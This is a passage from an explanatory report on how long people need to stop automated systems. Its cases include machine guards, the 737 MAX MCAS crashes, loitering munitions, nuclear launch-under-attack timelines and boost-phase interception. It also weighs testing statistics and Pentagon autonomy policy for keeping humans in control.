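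Suppose a press takes 0.3 seconds to stop, *DDS* is 100 mm and *Z* is 20 mm (illustrative figures). At 2,000 mm per second, the required distance is 720 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the standard allows the designer to recalculate with the walking speed, which gives 600 mm. If the factory has room for only 400 mm, the designer may not assume that workers will move their hands more slowly and has to change something else, for example by fitting a brake that stops the press in 0.14 seconds.

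A vehicle that drives around the factory needs a longer distance because it moves while the person approaches. If it travels at 1,000 mm per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes to a stop in another 0.5 seconds (also illustrative figures), it covers 550 mm. A person walking towards it covers 1,280 mm in the same 0.8 seconds. The two must be at least 1.83 metres apart when the sensor detects the person, before the designer adds *DDS* and *Z*.

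The standard excludes people who run, jump or fall, and applies only to people aged 14 or older. ISO requires designers to confirm that their machine fits these assumptions before they rely on the result.

### Allowing people a minimum time

A light curtain works without a human decision, but nuclear and chemical plants sometimes depend on an operator's judgement, so their designers have to allow time for it.

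In a nuclear safety analysis, designers are usually not allowed to count on any operator action during a set period after an accident begins, even though operators may well act sooner. Automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe during that period. Thirty minutes is a common figure in Europe, while the American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 has set times that depend on the event and the actions needed.

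Process-safety engineers, who work on hazards in chemical plants, start from the time between a fault and the accident it would cause if nobody intervened. Suppose a valve sticks open and will make a tank overflow in 20 minutes. An alarm sounds after 8 minutes, which leaves 12. If the operator needs 10 minutes to find the cause and close another valve, and the flow takes a minute to stop, the plant has one minute to spare. If the operator needs 15 minutes, the designers have to make the alarm sound earlier or install an automatic shut-off.

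A ship with 26 seconds to launch an interceptor could never meet a 30-minute rule. Weapon designers can still use the method of starting with the time people need and changing the design if it does not allow that much. But automatically firing a missile when people are too slow is riskier than automatically shutting down a reactor or closing a valve, which is nearly always safe.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system follows a different rule. Its computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map to calculate the last moment a recovery could begin. The system waits until the pilot has almost no time left, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that took over earlier would keep interrupting them. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by the time the system acts, so it mainly helps pilots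 who are unconscious or disoriented.

The same rule would suit an automatic abort. A weapon could leave the decision to its operator for as long as possible, then break off by itself if it was about to leave its approved area. The rule is a poor argument for automatic firing, because pulling up is almost always right when an aircraft is about to hit a hill, but firing at an unidentified aircraft near a ship may mean firing at an airliner.

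### The four seconds Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots had a working override, a pair of switches on the control stand that cut the power MCAS used to move the tail.

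Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure within one second and react within three more, ThePrint reports. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, this assumption helped to put the failure in the "major" category, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determines how much protection the design, procedures and training must provide, so the assumption about pilots' speed affected the whole system.

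Boeing had evidence against the guess. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). CBS News reports that the test data went back to 2012 and that the outcome appeared in six internal reports, but that Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers.

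Real crews were slower still. The crew in the Lion Air crash never worked out the problem. The day before, another crew flying the same aircraft needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise it and halt MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, realised what was happening and told them what to do.

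The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained the gap in its 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. In the simulator, Boeing had moved the tail directly, as MCAS would, so the test pilots had one problem to recognise. On the real flights, a faulty sensor caused several at once. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find the cause among these warnings, and the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how the warnings would affect pilots.

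MCAS also behaved differently from the failure Boeing expected pilots to recognise, in which the tail moves continuously. If a pilot corrected the movement, MCAS stopped and then started again five seconds later. It did this more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Situation awareness researcher Mica Endsley told Congress that the pilots' cues differed significantly from those of the failure in their checklist, which slowed their diagnosis.

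Surprise may have delayed them further. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a doctoral dissertation which found that startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities. This is a single study, and people can do simple tasks before they fully recover, but it suggests that four seconds is very short for a diagnosis.

The Ethiopian crew probably did use the switches. According to the NTSB, this left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to fly level. The recordings suggest that they later turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A test that stopped the clock when the pilots moved the switches would have counted their response as a success. For a weapon, the clock should run until the attack can no longer cause harm.

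Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong. Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but still "turned out to be incorrect" (quoted in AIN, 2019). A weapon maker that takes a response time from an official guideline could make the same mistake and still be able to document its compliance.

### A model requirement for a weapon

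A requirement for a weapon can extend the earlier statement of decision latency to cover the whole stop time. The following example uses the loitering munition described earlier, which dives at 50 metres per second and has to start turning 60 metres from its target to miss it. All figures are illustrative.

> In at least 99% of attacks on a wrong target, the munition starts to turn away within 9 seconds after the error becomes visible to its camera. The operator supervises three munitions and has been on a night watch for at least two hours. The link delays pictures and orders by 0.6 seconds each way and loses one message in ten. The munition may start a dive only if at least 10.8 seconds remain before its point of no return, the link is within these limits, and the operator has no other munition in a dive. Otherwise, it keeps circling. Operators stop no more than 5% of attacks on valid targets.

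The stop time is 9 seconds, of which the link and the munition take 3.2, leaving 5.8 for the operator. The 10.8 seconds add a 20% margin to the stop time to cover things such as worn parts or a relay that is slower in service than in the test. A known problem, such as operators who often take 8 seconds, needs a design change and should not be covered by the margin.

The limit also fixes the shortest dive, in the same way that stopping time fixes the position of a light curtain:

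**shortest dive = (speed × stop time) + turning distance + margin**

This gives (50 × 9) + 60 + 90, or 600 metres. A commander who wants to allow dives from 400 metres needs a slower munition or a faster way to stop it.

The rule about when a dive may start is just as important as the time limit, because conditions change during a mission. If the delay on the link rises from 0.6 to 1.6 seconds each way, the stop time rises to 11 seconds. Only 10.8 seconds are available, so the munition has to keep circling until the link recovers. The munition can measure the link's delay and its distance from the target, but not the operator's fatigue, which the unit has to control through its duty roster.

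This requirement covers only errors that are visible at the start of the dive or shortly afterwards. If a child runs into view when the munition is 300 metres away, less than 5 seconds remain before the point of no return, and the operator will probably be too late. Whoever approves the attack therefore has to choose a place where people are unlikely to appear, or openly accept the risk.

A ship under attack can't keep circling. If its crew needs 27 seconds to approve a launch but has only 26, as in the earlier example, the system should not offer a mode labelled "operator approval", and the captain must know beforehand that nobody will be able to check each launch.

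### Testing the whole path

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to test autonomous weapons, but testers also need a specific time limit to test against. To test the requirement above, they can measure the time from when a wrong target comes into the camera's view to when the munition starts to turn. Most trials can use a simulated munition with the real console, a realistic link and ordinary operators. A few flights with an inert munition should confirm that the simulator's response times are accurate.

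Testing the parts separately would be easier but could miss cases where several delays grow together, such as when a poor link both blurs the operator's picture and slows the order.

The trials should match the conditions in the requirement, with operators who are well into a night watch and supervising other munitions. Testers should set the link to its worst permitted delay and loss rate, and include outages of several seconds. They should also reproduce every alarm that would accompany a real fault, to avoid Boeing's mistake of leaving the alarms out.

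Wrong targets should appear without warning among valid ones. If half of all targets are wrong, operators will learn to expect them and respond faster than they would in service. If only one in ten is wrong, the test is more realistic, but presenting 299 wrong targets then takes 2,990 dives, or about 250 hours at five minutes each.

To check the 5% limit on unnecessary stops, testers have to score attacks on valid targets as well. They should also ask operators why they stopped each attack. An operator who aborted because the picture flickered, and only afterwards noticed the bus, was lucky and might not stop the next attack.

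### How many trials are enough

If a test produces no failures, the number of trials needed is:

***n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*), rounded up**

To demonstrate 95% reliability (*R*) at 95% confidence (*C*), testers need 59 successes in a row. If the true success rate were only 95%, a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time, so it is good evidence that the rate is higher. Demonstrating 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row.

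Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials:

| Reliability, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 trials | 93 trials | 124 trials |
| 99% | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |

Testers have to choose the column before they start. If they run 59 trials, see a failure and start over, they give a bad system a second chance to pass by luck.

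Good systems can also fail short tests. A system that stops 99% of wrong attacks in time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure, even though its success rate is clearly above 95%. To be fairly sure of passing the 299-trial test, a manufacturer needs a true success rate of around 99.9%. The alternative is a longer test that allows a few failures.

Machine builders take far fewer measurements. According to Pilz, they measure the stopping time ten times and use the highest value. This is reasonable for a brake, which takes about the same time on every stop. People's times vary much more, and ten successful trials with operators would support a reliability of only 74%.

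These numbers are correct only if the trials are independent, but trials with the same operator are not. An operator who tends to overlook buses, for example, will produce several related failures. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of trials per operator and *r* is the correlation between one operator's results. With ten operators, 30 wrong targets each and a correlation of 0.1 (an illustrative value), 300 trials are equivalent to only about 77 independent ones. With 50 operators and six wrong targets each, they are equivalent to 200. Recruiting more operators is therefore better than repeatedly testing the same ones.

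### What tests miss

Unannounced targets make operators less ready, but operators still know they are being tested. Bellamy (2019) reports that an international team of regulators raised this problem in its review of the 737 MAX, comparing test pilots' reactions to a malfunction with those of airline pilots, who are not expecting one. Testing a weapon only with the manufacturer's own staff would have the same weakness.

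Airports deal with a similar problem by adding fictional weapons to the X-ray images that security staff see during normal work. Armed forces could do something comparable on training watches, where an operator might see one false target a month. This would be slow, but it would come closer to measuring the effect of surprise than any planned trial.

Tests also cover only the situations that someone thought of. If 299 trials contain buses, ambulances and friendly vehicles, they provide little evidence about a wedding procession. Testers can reduce this problem by asking people outside the project, such as former operators and civilians who know the area, to write some of the scenarios.

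Test results can also go out of date. In 2016 Boeing expanded MCAS to work at low speeds as well. The NTSB found that pilots then re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and that Boeing kept the "major" category, but Aviation Week reports that Boeing failed to re-run its safety assessments on the updated software. In either account, nobody corrected the assumption about response time. A weapon contract should therefore name the changes that require new trials.

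After the weapon enters service, the force using it should keep measuring how often attempts to stop an attack come too late. Suppose three of 40 real attempts are late. If the weapon met a 99% requirement, the chance of three or more late stops would be less than 1%, so the force should suspend these attacks and find out what has changed.

### What the GAO found in Pentagon AI projects

Current practice gives little reason to assume that armed forces do this routinely. On 14 October 2026 the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, whose tasks included identifying targets automatically and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*,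 they gave these answers:

- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from 2021.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

The last two answers matter most for time limits. If a project's requirements don't include a time limit, testers have nothing to measure against, and without monitoring nobody will notice when operators become slower. But the survey was about responsible AI in general and did not measure stop times. It covered ten selected projects out of more than 300, some at an early stage, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

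The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. The office that promotes them is also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. The working council that shares advice between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

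The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports, but had made neither change by 22 October. Officials had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued for fewer checks of this kind. In a speech in January 2026, he complained of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years, and said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". By contrast, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He thinks good testing helps operators understand what a system can and cannot do.

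Hegseth complains about delay, but a timing test need not cause much. In the example above, 50 operators could each spend three nights at a console and meet 18 wrong targets among 180 dives. Even after allowing for the correlation between each operator's results, those 900 encounters with wrong targets would provide more information than 299 independent trials. With ten consoles, the dives would take 15 nights, although preparing the scenarios would take longer.

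## Nuclear launch and boost-phase interception

Nobody can put a president through 299 realistic trials of a nuclear attack. Estimates of how long a president would have to decide therefore come from reconstructed procedures, memoirs and false alarms. They describe a window of minutes, which is generous beside a ship's 26 seconds, but a mistake could kill millions of people. Anyone trying to shoot down a nuclear missile while its engine is still burning has much less time, although a mistake would usually do less harm. (Figures in this section are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.)

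### Where the thirty minutes go

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Under an option called launch under attack, the US can fire its land-based missiles during that half hour, before Russian warheads destroy them in their silos. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and a critic of keeping missiles ready for such a launch, reconstructed the sequence for launch under attack minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

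| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missile's exhaust |
| By 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars pick up the missiles |
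| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president's seven minutes are the time left after the other steps. The first warheads may arrive at 27 minutes and the missiles need five minutes to leave their silos, so crews have to start firing at 22 minutes. Sending and checking the order takes five minutes, so the president has to decide by 17 minutes. If staff need two extra minutes to reach the president, five remain for the decision.

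The radars confirm the attack between 10 and 15 minutes after launch. If confirmation comes at 15 minutes, a president who waits for it has two of those seven minutes left.

Published estimates of the president's decision time differ widely. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows "at best 2-3 minutes". Robert Gates, later defence secretary, gave three to seven minutes in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives "at most twelve". The estimates may differ partly because they count from different points. Blair's timetable gives the president 8 to 13 minutes from being notified by staff, but seven from the end of the briefing. None of these figures comes from measuring how long a decision takes.

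Command delay is short because the president alone has the authority to order a launch. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers, but the president does not need their agreement. Blair adds that advisers sometimes fail to join in time during exercises and real alarms, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

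Missiles from a submarine near the coast would arrive sooner. One that took 12 minutes to reach Washington would explode two minutes after the briefing in Blair's timetable. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Their study for Congress, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, was produced by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre.

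### How officers dismissed a false alarm

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained what happened next in a report to President Carter, attached to a memo by William Odom (1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser.

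NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. But the command posts at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command also received data straight from the sensors. Within 60 seconds, officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. They held a conference and dismissed the alarm less than six minutes after it began.

Most of that time was spent on a simple comparison between two sources of information, which worked because the second source did not pass through the faulty display. If every command post had received only NORAD's processed picture, another six minutes studying it might not have helped.

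In the meantime, according to the National Security Archive, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Gates's memoir describes Odom telephoning Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then calling back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from waking Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates is retelling what Brzezinski told him, so the exact timing deserves some caution.

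The sources also disagree about when NORAD reached its conclusion. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD ruled out an attack after eight minutes, not six. A National Security Archive headline also gives eight minutes, but says NORAD concluded that an attack *was* under way. If the headline is right, NORAD, whose display was faulty, still believed the false alarm two minutes after officials had, according to Brown, dismissed it.

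### What the record of false alarms can prove

Missile warnings can pass through three levels of conference, and only the third includes the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives counts for January 1979 to June 1980. Officers held 3,703 routine conferences in that period and another 147, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the second level and none reached the third.

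This record is good but short. Under the earlier formula for trials without a failure, 147 correct results support a reliability of only 98% at 95% confidence. At two alarms a week, that would allow about two failures a year. The four alarms at the second level support a reliability of just 47%. Later years have added to the record, and Chambers and colleagues report that officials correctly identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision. They consider a launch when there is no attack at all extremely unlikely, and worry more that a president would misread the situation during a real war.

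The political scientist Scott Sagan, however, argues that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, according to the National Security Archive's summary. Officers dismissed the 1979 alarm partly on technical evidence. That evidence would have been the same in a crisis, but they might have been less willing to believe it.

Fixing one fault also does not prevent the next. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip replaced zeros with the digit 2 in NORAD's messages, which then reported missiles that did not exist. Command posts recognised the data as false within minutes, but the incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). An ICBM's flight takes about as long. Engineers then modified the program to recognise the error, but it did not immediately identify a similar one three days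 later.

NORAD had been testing its lines with messages in the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. It later switched to a format with no missile count. Strategic Air Command also changed its instructions to its duty officer, who had been told to alert bomber crews at any sign of an attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensor data first.

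### Why nobody can recall a missile from a silo

Bomber crews started their engines during both alarms of June 1980 and shut them down when each alarm passed. Bombers can also turn back after takeoff. In Blair's timetable, bombers based in the United States would not release their weapons until at least eight hours after the Russian launch.

An ICBM cannot be recalled or disarmed after launch, although it may take another half hour to reach its target. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes, and then the warheads coast towards their targets. The warheads have no engine to turn them round and no receiver to accept an order to disarm.

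In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel pointed out that nobody can destroy an armed missile in flight the way a safety officer can destroy a test missile. He thought this was a choice rather than a necessity. He found it odd because the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in a 1971 agreement to make every effort to destroy a weapon launched by accident, or make it harmless. He searched archives and questioned officials, and found no government study of how to do it.

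### Frankel's destruct system

Frankel proposed that each country watch for its own launches, using satellites and sensors near the silos. A control centre would compare each launch with the orders actually given. If a launch was unauthorised, someone with the authority to order launches could also order the missile's destruction. A satellite would then relay a coded signal to the warhead. He calculated that a transmitter of about 12 watts in geostationary orbit would be strong enough.

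Destroying the missile while its engines are still burning would be simplest, because test missiles already carry the equipment to do this. But detecting the launch, checking whether it was authorised and sending the order could easily take longer than the engines burn. Frankel therefore wanted to destroy the warheads in space, near the top of their path. This would also keep the effects away from people on the ground.

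The country under threat would have to believe that the danger was over. Disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but other countries could not see that it had been done. A conventional explosion might be faked. Frankel's most convincing option was a nuclear explosion of very low yield, which the other side could verify by detecting the X-rays. For a cruise missile, he suggested disarming the warhead and sending the missile to an uninhabited place, at a height where others could watch it.

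The main objection is that an enemy might use the system to destroy missiles launched on purpose. General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command made a similar argument, and his command refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles, according to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, a company article that quotes Power and the journalist Eric Schlosser. Frankel answered the objection in several steps.

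- **Guessing the code.** A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepts only 100 attempts, the chance of a correct guess is about one in 43 million.
- **Intercepting it.** Each code would be a random number, and the missile field would encrypt it with another random number before sending it to the control centre. An eavesdropper would learn nothing from it.
- **Stealing it.** Several centres could each hold part of a code, so that a spy in one of them could not destroy a missile.
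- **Switching the system off.** Once leaders had made an irrevocable decision to attack, they could send a second code that permanently disabled the destruct receiver.

Frankel's replies are convincing about guessing and interception, which are much the same problems as in authenticating any other stop order. Espionage is harder to counter, and he concedes that no general principle can reduce its probability to zero. He relies on the disable code to deal with the remaining risk, but a missile whose receiver is off is again impossible to stop.

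For that reason, he would not send the disable code immediately after a launch on warning of an attack. His system would also gain the most time in this case. In Blair's timetable, US missiles leave their silos from minute 22 and strike between minutes 50 and 60. By minute 30, the Russian warheads have either exploded or failed to arrive. If none arrive, the president has at least 20 minutes to destroy the US missiles. If warheads do arrive, the president can send the disable code. The codes would be open to theft or misuse for perhaps ten minutes, and real explosions might cut the links that carry either code.

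Russia's reaction is the harder problem. Its satellites would detect the American launch, and its leaders would also face a 30-minute deadline. They might fire before the Americans destroyed the American missiles, or refuse to believe a telephone call promising to destroy them. Frankel therefore wants automatic communication with the threatened country. He also mentions the worry that a president who could abort an attack might launch one as a bluff, but thinks the history of the previous 40 years makes this unrealistic.

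Retired submarine commanders gave him a more practical objection, that the system would add complexity and make missiles less reliable. They disliked it less than locks that would stop them launching without a code, because destroying a missile after launch would not interfere with their command.

### Removing the deadline or deciding faster

The seven-minute limit exists only if the president wants to fire the ICBMs before they are destroyed. A president willing to absorb the attack and retaliate with submarines could take hours to decide. Dropping launch under attack would remove the deadline. A faster conference can only shift a few minutes from one step to another.

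Odom was among those who wanted to cancel the option, partly because the nuclear explosions from such a strike could destroy American missiles arriving in a later one (National Security Archive, 2019). As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental launch.

Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option to launch under attack. They argue that an attacker who might face hundreds of warheads within minutes has less reason to attempt a disarming strike, and that a president who expected to lose contact with the forces might need to act early. But their study also weakens the case for hurrying, because it describes submarines on patrol as highly survivable and notes that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. The dispute is about how much deterrence the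 ICBMs add to what the submarines already provide, and whether that is worth the risk of a mistaken launch. There is no reliable estimate of either the added deterrence or the risk.

A US government review in 2010 rejected physical changes that would make missiles slower to fire because, in a crisis, an enemy might attack before the missiles were ready again. That objection is much weaker against a president's decision to keep the missiles ready but never fire them on warning alone.

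For those who keep the option, Chambers and colleagues suggest using the time better by having advisers rehearse, making displays of the threat clearer, and preparing a handbook for each nuclear-armed adversary before a crisis. If better procedures let staff reach the president in two minutes instead of five, for example, the president would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven.

Shortening the assessment would be more dangerous. In 1979 officers needed almost six minutes to dismiss the alarm, while Blair's timetable requires a first judgement only three minutes after detection. If the warning teams had to report sooner, the president might gain a minute but receive a false warning that another minute of checking would have caught.

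Two of the study's other suggestions, both expensive, would reduce the need to decide quickly. Mobile ICBMs would be harder to destroy, so a president would lose less by waiting, and more resilient communications would ensure that an order could still get through after an attack.

### Promises to keep people in control

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either joint statement.

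None of these commitments sets a minimum decision time. A president who approved a launch two minutes after waking up would satisfy them, even if a computer had produced both the warning and the recommended response.

They also do not specify which human decides. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. According to the National Security Archive, if the system detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the ICBMs. The people in the loop would have been junior officers with little information beyond what the system gave them.

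### Hitting a missile while its engine burns

The boost phase is the part of a missile's flight when its engines are firing. The American Physical Society's 2003 study of boost-phase defence used burn times of about four minutes for liquid-fuelled ICBMs and three for solid-fuelled ones. A missile is an attractive target during this phase because it is bright and has not yet released its warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength*, which favours stronger missile defences, notes that the United States has no boost-phase system in service.

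President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which began the Golden Dome missile defence programme, called for interceptors in orbit that could destroy missiles during the boost phase. It contained no rule about who would authorise them to fire, or how quickly.

Boost-phase interception allows very little time. According to the abstract of *The "Golden Dome"*, an April 2026 American Physical Society conference talk, even an automatic system probably could not fire until 45 seconds after a solid-fuelled missile's engines start. It would usually need at least another 30 seconds to confirm that the object is an ICBM on an attacking path.

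If a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and an interceptor must hit it by 170 seconds, an interceptor launched at 75 seconds has 95 seconds to reach it. In Blair's timetable, the warning teams do not report their first judgement until minute 4, a minute after the engines have stopped. That leaves no time to consult the president about a boost-phase shot, so someone on duty would have to decide, or the president would have to authorise firing in advance.

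### What a few more seconds cost

Time spent deciding whether to fire leaves less time for the interceptor's flight. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) lists slow decisions, weather and signal transmission among the delays that reduce the usable burn time. A designer can compensate only by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer to the missile.

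The talk estimates that a system that allows 30 seconds to assess the situation would need 4,000 orbiting interceptors to defend the continental United States against one solid-fuelled ICBM, and 40,000 against ten. Most would be on the wrong side of the Earth at any given moment. The area an interceptor can cover grows roughly with the square of its flight time, so the number needed is roughly:

**interceptors ≈ 4,000 × (95 ÷ flight time in seconds)²**

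This assumes that the talk's figure applies to the missile in the example, and it ignores the time an interceptor needs to accelerate.

| Delay after the first possible shot | Flight time left | Interceptors needed for one missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 s | 2,300 |
| 30 s | 95 s | 4,000 |
| 40 s | 85 s | 5,000 |
| 60 s | 65 s | 8,500 |
| 90 s | 35 s | 29,000 |

The 30 seconds are for identifying the object. If a person then needs 10 seconds to approve the shot, the system needs about 1,000 more interceptors, and a 30-second approval requires about 4,500 more. Budget officials may well question whether human approval is worth the added expense. Against a liquid-fuelled missile that burns for a minute longer, the same 4,000 interceptors would allow a delay of 90 seconds, but an attacker can choose solid fuel. According to the talk, attackers could also shorten the burn further to defeat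 such a system. With a burn of 130 seconds, a 30-second delay would leave 45 seconds of flight and require about 18,000 interceptors.

The harm from a mistaken interception depends on what the interceptor hits. If faulty data indicated a missile that did not exist, as in 1979, the interceptor would probably hit nothing and burn up or stay in orbit. If it destroyed a crewed rocket or a nuclear power's test missile, it could kill people or start a war. Under the rule for what a system should do when time runs out, firing an interceptor by default is therefore easier to justify than launching nuclear weapons by default, provided that the system excludes known space launches.

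An interceptor that can accept a stop order in flight would give people more time without more satellites. Suppose the system fires automatically at 45 seconds and the nearest interceptor needs 95 seconds to arrive, so it would hit at 140 seconds. If the assessment is complete at 75 seconds and a stop order works until three seconds before impact, a person has about a minute to call the interceptor off, less the communication delay.

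If the system fires an interceptor before a human has decided, the human can only veto the engagement by calling the interceptor off in flight, and every false alarm uses up an interceptor. With roughly 300 space launches a year worldwide, a system that fired at each one would lose about 300 interceptors a year, and each loss would leave a temporary gap in the defence. Excluding launches that countries announce beforehand would prevent most of that waste, but an attacker could disguise a missile attack by announcing a space launch.

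## Time limits in law and policy

Directive 3000.09 limits how long an autonomous weapon may keep attacking but sets no minimum time for a person to decide. A weapon that cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask for operator input. For example, if a commander sends a munition to search a valley for ten minutes and it finds nothing in that time, it must stop searching or ask. (Figures in this section are illustrative unless attributed to a source.) But the commander could have chosen two hours instead, and an operator could approve a request for input after one second.

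The directive's other safeguards don't set a time limit in seconds either. Operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after any changes. Two weapons could meet all these requirements even if one took 9 seconds to abort and the other took 90.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this review operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they target only objects, not people. A saturation attack sends more threats at once than the defence can easily handle. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this description, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.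 Long experience with such systems is a fair argument for the exemption, but the shortage of time during an attack isn't, because officials would carry out the review years earlier.

According to Lawfare, the directive only sets out when a weapon needs extra review and neither bans nor permits any particular type. Breaking Defense reports that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 edition, said it does not cover the science and technology stage. Engineers may choose a weapon's communication link and abort function at that stage, when changing them is still cheap. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons.

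The directive's central standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States deliberately left this vague because the right level depends on the situation, and Just Security lists the time available as one of the factors. Flexibility makes sense because no single time limit suits both a ship with 26 seconds to fire and a strike planned overnight. However, without any number, testers have nothing to measure. The directive could solve this by requiring each programme to set and test its own time limit, as in the model requirement for the loitering munition.

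It also sets no general limit on how old an operator's choice of target may be. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one or whether the original choice has lapsed. A commander who wants it to lapse has to set a time limit before launch.

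### The overdue revision and the defence bill

In 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

The directive allows the military to develop weapons that select and engage targets on their own, and it does not require a human operator to be in the loop. A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

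The Pentagon has set firmer dates for other work on autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule issued on 30 November for a new headquarters that would bring the military's drone programmes together. The Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. The milestones Vincent lists do not include a revised directive.

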